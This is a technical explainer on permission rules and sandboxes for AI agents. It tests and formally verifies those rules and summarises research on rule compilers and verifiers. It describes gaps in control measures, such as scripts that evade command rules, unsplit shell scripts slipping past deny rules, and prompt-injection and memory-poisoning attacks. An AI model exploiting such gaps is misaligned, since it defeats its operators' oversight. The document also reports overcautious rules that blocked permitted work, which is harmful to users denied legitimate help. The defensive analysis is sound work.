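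That rule gets harder to remove over time. SecureAuth warns that deleting it affects the whole organisation, and every agent that relies on it loses access at once. Before deleting it, the operator can use the audit log to find the calls that only "Allow all" permits and write narrower rules for those that agents need. With a deny default, the operator would have done the same review one tool at a time, before agents depended on each tool.

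## Whether the rules catch what they are meant to catch

The second rule on the coding agent's list denies "git push \*". The rule is meant to stop uploads, but the engine only compares the text of each command with a pattern. The guarantees about order hold whatever calls each rule matches, even if those are not the calls it was meant to match.

A rule can miss calls that its author wants it to match, and it can also match calls that its author didn't intend. How much each mistake matters depends on the rule's effect.

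| | Deny rule | Allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missed call (W \ M) | A forbidden action may run | A harmless action stays blocked or needs approval |
| Unwanted match (M \ W) | A harmless action stays blocked | A forbidden action may run |

An author who can't make M equal to W should therefore let deny patterns match too much and allow patterns too little.

### Broad denials and narrow permissions

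Anthropic built this asymmetry into Claude Code, so the same pattern can cover more calls in a deny rule than in an allow rule.

| What the rule has to match | As a deny rule | As an allow rule |
|---|---|---|
| A file reached through a link | Applies if either path matches | Applies only if both paths match |
| A command with several parts | Applies if any part matches | Covers only the parts it matches |
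| The folder pattern `secrets/**` | Covers folders of that name at any depth | Covers only the one directly inside the current folder |
| A command that first sets a variable | Ignores the variable | Ignores it only if the variable is known to be safe |
| A wildcard in a tool's name | Works anywhere in the name | Works only after the name of a particular MCP server |

Suppose a user allows `npm *`, which runs a JavaScript project's scripts, and denies `git push *`. The agent proposes `npm test && git push origin main`, which runs the tests and then uploads the project. Claude Code blocks the whole command because the deny rule matches its second part. Without the deny rule, Claude Code would ask the user, because the allow rule covers only the tests.

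For a command with parts c₁, …, cₖ, leaving ask rules aside, Claude Code applies these tests:

block if cᵢ ∈ D for at least one i

run without a prompt if cᵢ ∈ A for every i

The same logic applies to linked files, with the requested path and the link's destination in place of the parts. Because one bad feature is enough to block a call but one good feature isn't enough to allow it, Claude Code lets deny and ask rules, but not allow rules, test a single argument of a tool, such as the model that a subagent will use.

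Deny rules can be too broad, because people weaken rules that get in their way. Hoop describes a rule meant to stop changes to the "customers" table. Unless its author restricts it to writes, the rule also blocks a statement that only reads "customers" and copies the result into another table. Hoop warns that such false alarms teach operators to loosen a rule "until it protects nothing".

### Matching what a call does

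An engine can reduce both kinds of mistake by working out what a call does before applying the rules. Hoop can search for forbidden words anywhere in a database statement. It also offers an "operation" rule, which classifies the statement by its most consequential effect. The table compares a word list containing "drop" and "delete" with an operation rule that denies the same two actions.

| Statement | Word list | Operation rule |
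|---|---|---|
| Return the text "DROP TABLE customers" | Deny | Allow |
| Show how the database would carry out a deletion, without running it | Deny | Allow |
| Run a deletion and show how the database carried it out | Deny | Deny |
| Delete rows inside a query that counts them | Deny | Deny |

The word list blocks two statements that change nothing. A rule that checked only the first word of each statement would make the opposite mistake and let the last two through, because neither begins with "delete".

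This approach depends on the engine's parser. Hoop compared its parser with PostgreSQL's grammar on 74 statements, and the results matched on 72. Hoop's parser marked the other two as unreadable. Even a perfect parser can miss a change to data if the query calls a function stored in the database, since the query's text doesn't show what the function does. Hoop doesn't flag these calls, because ordinary counts and sums are function calls too.

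According to OpenAI, Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by any of four common operators. If it also uses variables, wildcards, redirected output or similar features, Codex treats the whole script as one command.

Codex checks some shell scripts whole instead of splitting them into separate commands, which OpenAI calls conservative. That is true of allow rules, because permission for one command doesn't extend to a longer script that contains it. It is less clear for deny rules, because Codex compares each rule with a command's opening words, and an unsplit script opens with the name of the shell. A rule forbidding a command inside the script therefore doesn't match, and whether the script runs depends on Codex's other protections. Claude Code is stricter, since it asks the user about shell commands that it can't fully parse.

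### Sandboxing as a second layer

The main weakness of command rules is that a program can often reach the same result in more than one way, and better parsing doesn't remove it. Anthropic acknowledges that a deny or ask rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also describes patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments, for instance to one website, as fragile.

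File rules have a similar limit. In Claude Code, they cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading or writing files. They don't cover a script that opens files directly, because the engine checks only the command that starts the script.

UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, describes deny patterns for commands as protection against accidents. The instructor's own configuration lets the agent run every shell command except those blocked by about 20 deny rules for well-known disasters, such as erasing a disk. The instructor can work this way because everything important is already saved elsewhere and a person reviews the agent's changes. The slides tell students not to start with that configuration.

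A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a process can reach. The same limits apply to any process that the first one starts, however the agent worded the command. If a sandbox blocks the folder that holds a user's private keys, a script can't read them either. According to UT Austin, the sandbox in Claude Code is off until the user turns it on.

The sandbox can't replace the rules, because it has less information about what a call is for. An agent that is allowed to upload to the documentation needs network access to the server that holds the project, which also holds the main line of work. Only a rule, or a restriction on the server itself, can allow uploads to the documentation while blocking uploads to the main line of work. Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start, so it wouldn't stop an agent from paying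 an invoice through an MCP server.

Turning on the sandbox can also remove confirmation prompts. By default, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking, even if the user has an ask rule for the whole shell tool. Narrower ask rules, such as one for `git push *`, still apply. A user who wants to keep certain confirmations should therefore write ask rules for those commands before turning on the sandbox.

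### Testing a rule set

The easiest way to test a rule is to list the calls it should match and the calls it shouldn't. In Codex, an author can put these lists beside the rule. The rule that denies uploads, for example, should match `git push origin main` but not `git pull`. Calls close to the boundary are the most useful to list, because few patterns wrongly match unrelated calls.

The second list, of calls a rule shouldn't match, may include some that the author would have liked it to match. OpenAI's sample rule covers a command that displays a proposed code change, and one of the calls on its second list makes the same request with the words in a different order. That call is listed because of a limit of the pattern language, so the example will keep passing whether or not the author wanted the rule to cover it.

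Other tests apply to the whole list.

| Test | What to do | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Put the deny rules in a different order | Every call keeps its verdict |
| Added denial | Insert a new deny rule | No denied call becomes allowed, and the engine denies every call that the new rule matches |
| Unlisted tool | Call a tool that no rule mentions | The engine gives the intended default verdict |
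| Forced error | Omit a field or disconnect a service | The engine blocks the call, unless the operator chose otherwise |

A tester can check ten deny rules without trying all 3,628,800 possible orders. Running the list forwards and then backwards puts every pair of rules in both relative orders. This can expose a rule that changes something another rule reads, as long as a test call triggers both and no third rule blocks the call regardless of order. Faults that appear only when three rules run in a particular order may need random shuffles. Each shuffle has a one-in-six chance of producing that order, so the chance that 20 shuffles all miss it is (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6 per cent.

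The tester has to reset counters and session labels before each run, or the previous run may change the verdict. After shuffling the rules, the tester should compare only the verdicts, because the reported reason can legitimately change.

The second half of the added-denial test detects shadowed rules. When a new deny rule is placed below a broad allow rule under first-match evaluation, it passes the first half of the test because adding it doesn't allow any call that was previously denied. It fails the second half because the allow rule matches first on some of the calls the new rule was written to stop, so those calls still run.

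In the unlisted-tool test, the tester can call a tool by an invented name to see what the default does. The tester should also try every tool on a newly connected MCP server, since a wildcard in an old allow rule may cover some of them.

To force errors, the tester can take each deny rule and, for every field it reads, send a call without that field. In the earlier payment example, the tester would send one payment without an amount and another without a recipient. A tester who checks only the verdict can miss a fault, because another rule may block the call.

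Cedar's test runner lets each test specify the expected verdict, the policies that should have contributed to it and the number of policies that should have failed. Suppose a test checks that an intern can't delete a list, and one policy forbids this while no policy permits it. If somebody removes that policy, Cedar still denies the request, but only by default. A test that checked only the verdict would still pass, although a permit added later could now let interns delete lists.

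All these tests use calls that somebody thought of, and real traffic includes others. Hoop recommends testing new rules on a staging copy of a database, with real kinds of query, before using the rules in production. An operator can also have a rule report its matches to Open Policy Agent, which allows the queries while the operator reads the reports.

In UT Austin's homework, students ask Codex to write a file outside its permitted folders, deny its request for approval, and check that the file was not created. Testing only the rules would miss a fault in the software that enforces them.

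### What formal analysis can prove

Cedar's analysis tools can check policies against every request that fits the developer's schema. They translate the policies into logical formulas and pass these to a solver. To compare an old set of policies with a new one, the solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies. It either finds such a request, which the tool shows to the author, or proves that none exists.

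According to *Cedar*, the translation is sound, complete and decidable, so the tool doesn't miss differences, doesn't report false ones, and can in principle always reach an answer. *SymCert* describes a framework for building such analyses and proving in Lean that they are sound and complete. These guarantees are possible because Cedar's designers kept the language small. A hook script can contain any program, and no tool can answer the same questions for every program.

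With A(P) for the requests that policy set P allows, a comparison has four possible results, which AWS names as follows:

equivalent: A(P) = A(P′)

more permissive: A(P) ⊂ A(P′)

less permissive: A(P′) ⊂ A(P)

incomparable: each set allows something that the other denies

Adding a prohibition should give a result of "equivalent" or "less permissive". Either result proves that the change allows no new requests among those covered by the schema, which the added-denial test can only check on examples. An "equivalent" result is still worth investigating, because the new prohibition doesn't block anything that used to be allowed.

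The tools can also find faults within a single set of policies. They report permits that can never allow anything because their conditions contradict each other, permits that a prohibition completely overrides, and kinds of action that the policies always deny. Cedar's command-line program can prove that a policy never causes an error, which is especially useful for prohibitions because Cedar ignores any that do.

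Cedar denies by default, so a policy set containing only a prohibition on deleting files allows nothing, and neither does a set containing only a prohibition on sending email. The two sets are equivalent in the sense above, although they prohibit different actions. Cedar therefore has a separate comparison that checks whether two policies match the same requests.

An organisation can also write some of its requirements as policies. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies, relies on this. Suppose L allows only what users must be able to do, and U allows everything they could ever be permitted to do. The tool can then check whether a proposed policy P stays between them:

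A(L) ⊆ A(P) ⊆ A(U)

If P goes outside these limits, the solver gives an example of a request that P wrongly allows or denies. *AutoCedar* fixes the target from human-reviewed material before the model begins to write, so the model can't make its task easier by changing the target.

Someone still has to decide what belongs in L and U. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, a paper on Amazon's policy analysis, notes that users ultimately want to know "is my policy correct?" A solver can't answer that without a statement of what correct means. Amazon's storage customers can check whether their data is open to the public because Amazon wrote that question for them in response to a common worry. An organisation with an unusual rule has to write its own question, and might make the same mistake there as in the policy.

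The analysis also assumes that the schema describes the real system. Cedar's security guide makes the author responsible for this. If the schema lists a payment's recipient but the payment tool also accepts a forwarding address, the solver can prove that every recipient is approved even though the money goes to the forwarding address instead.

### Proofs about model-written policies

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, applied formal proof to policies that a language model writes as ordinary Python code. The user describes a restriction in plain language. The model writes a function p that decides whether to allow an action, along with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. The system tests the function on examples, and a program called Nagini then tries to prove

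{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold when p starts, the conditions C_post will hold when p finishes. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

The main experiment used a benchmark with four kinds of attack, including planted instructions and false entries in an agent's memory. Instead of using the code, the strongest baseline asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy. Both defences reduced attack success to zero with all four models tested, but they differed in how many of the user's tasks the agents completed.

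| Model | No attack, no defence | Asking a model directly | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Some of this advantage may come from what VeriGuard does after it finds a violation. In the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it blocked the tool call and asked the agent to make a new plan. When Miculicich and colleagues only blocked the action, agents completed 38.1 per cent of tasks, slightly fewer than with the baseline.

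The results don't show how much the proofs contributed. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, writing the policy cut average attack success from 53.5 to about 10 per cent, and further checks reduced it to zero before the proof step. A proof could still rule out faults that the benchmark doesn't test.

VeriGuard classified every request correctly on a hospital benchmark where users may read only certain databases. On a benchmark of restricted web tasks, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99 per cent of forbidden actions, but about 9 per cent of the actions it blocked were legitimate. AGrail, which keeps a memory of earlier safety checks, was more accurate overall on the web benchmark, at 98.4 per cent against VeriGuard's 95.1.

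The proof shows that the code satisfies conditions written by a language model, but those conditions may not match what the user meant. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check them. A language model also extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text each time the policy runs, so a proven function can still reach the wrong verdict if the model gets an input wrong.

### From written policies to rules

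*NOMOS* tested a different way to turn a written policy into rules, and measured how often the first attempt goes wrong. A language model reads each clause of a customer-service policy and proposes rules five times, choosing each condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared. Simple checks then compare every proposed rule with the tool descriptions, and a majority vote decides which of the rules that pass to keep.

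The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. One clause required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. When the researchers repeated the process without checks or voting, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never have worked.

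A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy required agents to make sure that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. The researchers found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without the rules had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. This test doesn't require invented examples, but it can't be used to check a rule for a tool that never appears in the recordings.

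The main experiment included 250 airline conversations and 456 shop conversations with simulated customers under each condition. A separate set of handwritten rules measured how many of the agent's changes to bookings, orders and other records broke the policy.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, compiled rules | Shop, no rules | Shop, compiled rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
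| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The differences in the middle row could be due to chance, but those in the bottom row are statistically significant. If one reads the policy as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes, many of the shop's original violations disappear, and its gain in the bottom row shrinks to 0.7 percentage points. The airline's gain remains significant under that reading.

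The researchers also compared the compiled airline rules with their own version of PolicyGuard, the model-based verifier that made conversations take much longer. Agents completed 47.2 per cent of tasks with the verifier and 47.6 per cent with the rules, not a meaningful difference. But the verifier's quality depended on its model. When it used a locally run model, agents succeeded in all five attempts on only 16 per cent of tasks, compared with 32 per cent under the compiled rules.

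The airline rules wrongly refused some requests. The policy bars changes to basic-economy flights but lets customers move to a different cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both. A second set of rules is a weak check if its author makes the same assumptions, and the handwritten rules contained the same mistake. Under those rules, the wrong refusals counted as correct and permitted upgrades counted as violations. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they had another model review individual refusals and then checked its objections against the transcripts.

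In an experiment with attacks on AgentDojo, some rules looked sensible but never matched because they relied on the wrong field name. The model had attached a condition about unknown recipients to tools that had no argument called `recipient`. One email tool, for example, called the argument `recipients`.

On the tasks that involved Slack, attackers' calls ran in 15 of 105 cases. A follow-up test replaced the faulty condition with a broader one, and none of the attacks got through. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent with no rules. The broader condition, which followed the advice to deny broadly, refused any target that the user hadn't named, so it also blocked many legitimate tasks in which the agent had to look up people or web addresses.

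### Correct rules and missing rules

A set of rules can be correct and still incomplete. Each rule may match exactly the calls its author had in mind while no rule covers some other action that the organisation wants to forbid. If Wᵢ is what the author of rule i wants to block and H is everything that the organisation wants to block, the two requirements are:

correct: Mᵢ = Wᵢ for every rule i

complete: H ⊆ M₁ ∪ … ∪ Mₙ

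*NOMOS* has gaps of this kind. Its compiler proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 broke two clauses that no compiled rule covered, one on where refunds go and one on exchanging an item for itself. These violations were counted only because the handwritten rules included both clauses, so violations of a clause missing from both the compiled and handwritten rules would not be counted.

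Completeness is harder to test when the danger lies in a sequence of calls. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, describe an agent that reads database records and then updates a GitHub project. Each step is acceptable by itself, but together they may send private records to an outside service. They wrote 20 labelled scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with several, and compared three ways of applying a policy: logical rules, ordinary program code and a language model. All three gave the correct verdict every time.

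They then removed parts of the policy to see what the scores depended on.

| Version | Correct verdicts | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, with the full policy | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Program code without rules about sequences | 16 of 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Program code with further rules and exceptions removed | 12 of 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Language model without detailed instructions | 15 of 20 | 4 | 1 |

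Without the sequence rules, the program still classified every individual action correctly, so a test suite without sequences would not have revealed the damage.

The perfect scores are weak evidence that the rules are complete, because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios alongside the rules. Even if the 20 scenarios had been a random sample of real cases, a policy that got about 14 per cent of such cases wrong would have had a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 20.

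A separate test used the policies to screen tools before an agent could use them. It included eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions that kept the original descriptions. At the best setting, the logical rules rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, for a deny-class F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of rejections that were right with the share of malicious tools caught.) But the rules also restricted all eight harmless tools. Adding evidence from the tools' source code caught one more malicious tool but caused two harmless ones to be rejected.

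Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a wrong fixed rule gives the same wrong answer every time. They recommend mutation tests, in which a tester breaks the policy to see whether any test fails. For example, the tester could delete the rule against "rm \*" from the coding agent's list and rerun every test. If they all pass, either no test checks that rule or another rule blocks the same test calls.

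Mutation testing can reveal missing tests but not missing rules. To find missing rules, Ravindran and Deochake recommend scenarios written by independent authors. Ideally, those authors would work from the organisation's written policy without seeing the rules, so that they don't inherit the rule writer's assumptions about what an agent might do.
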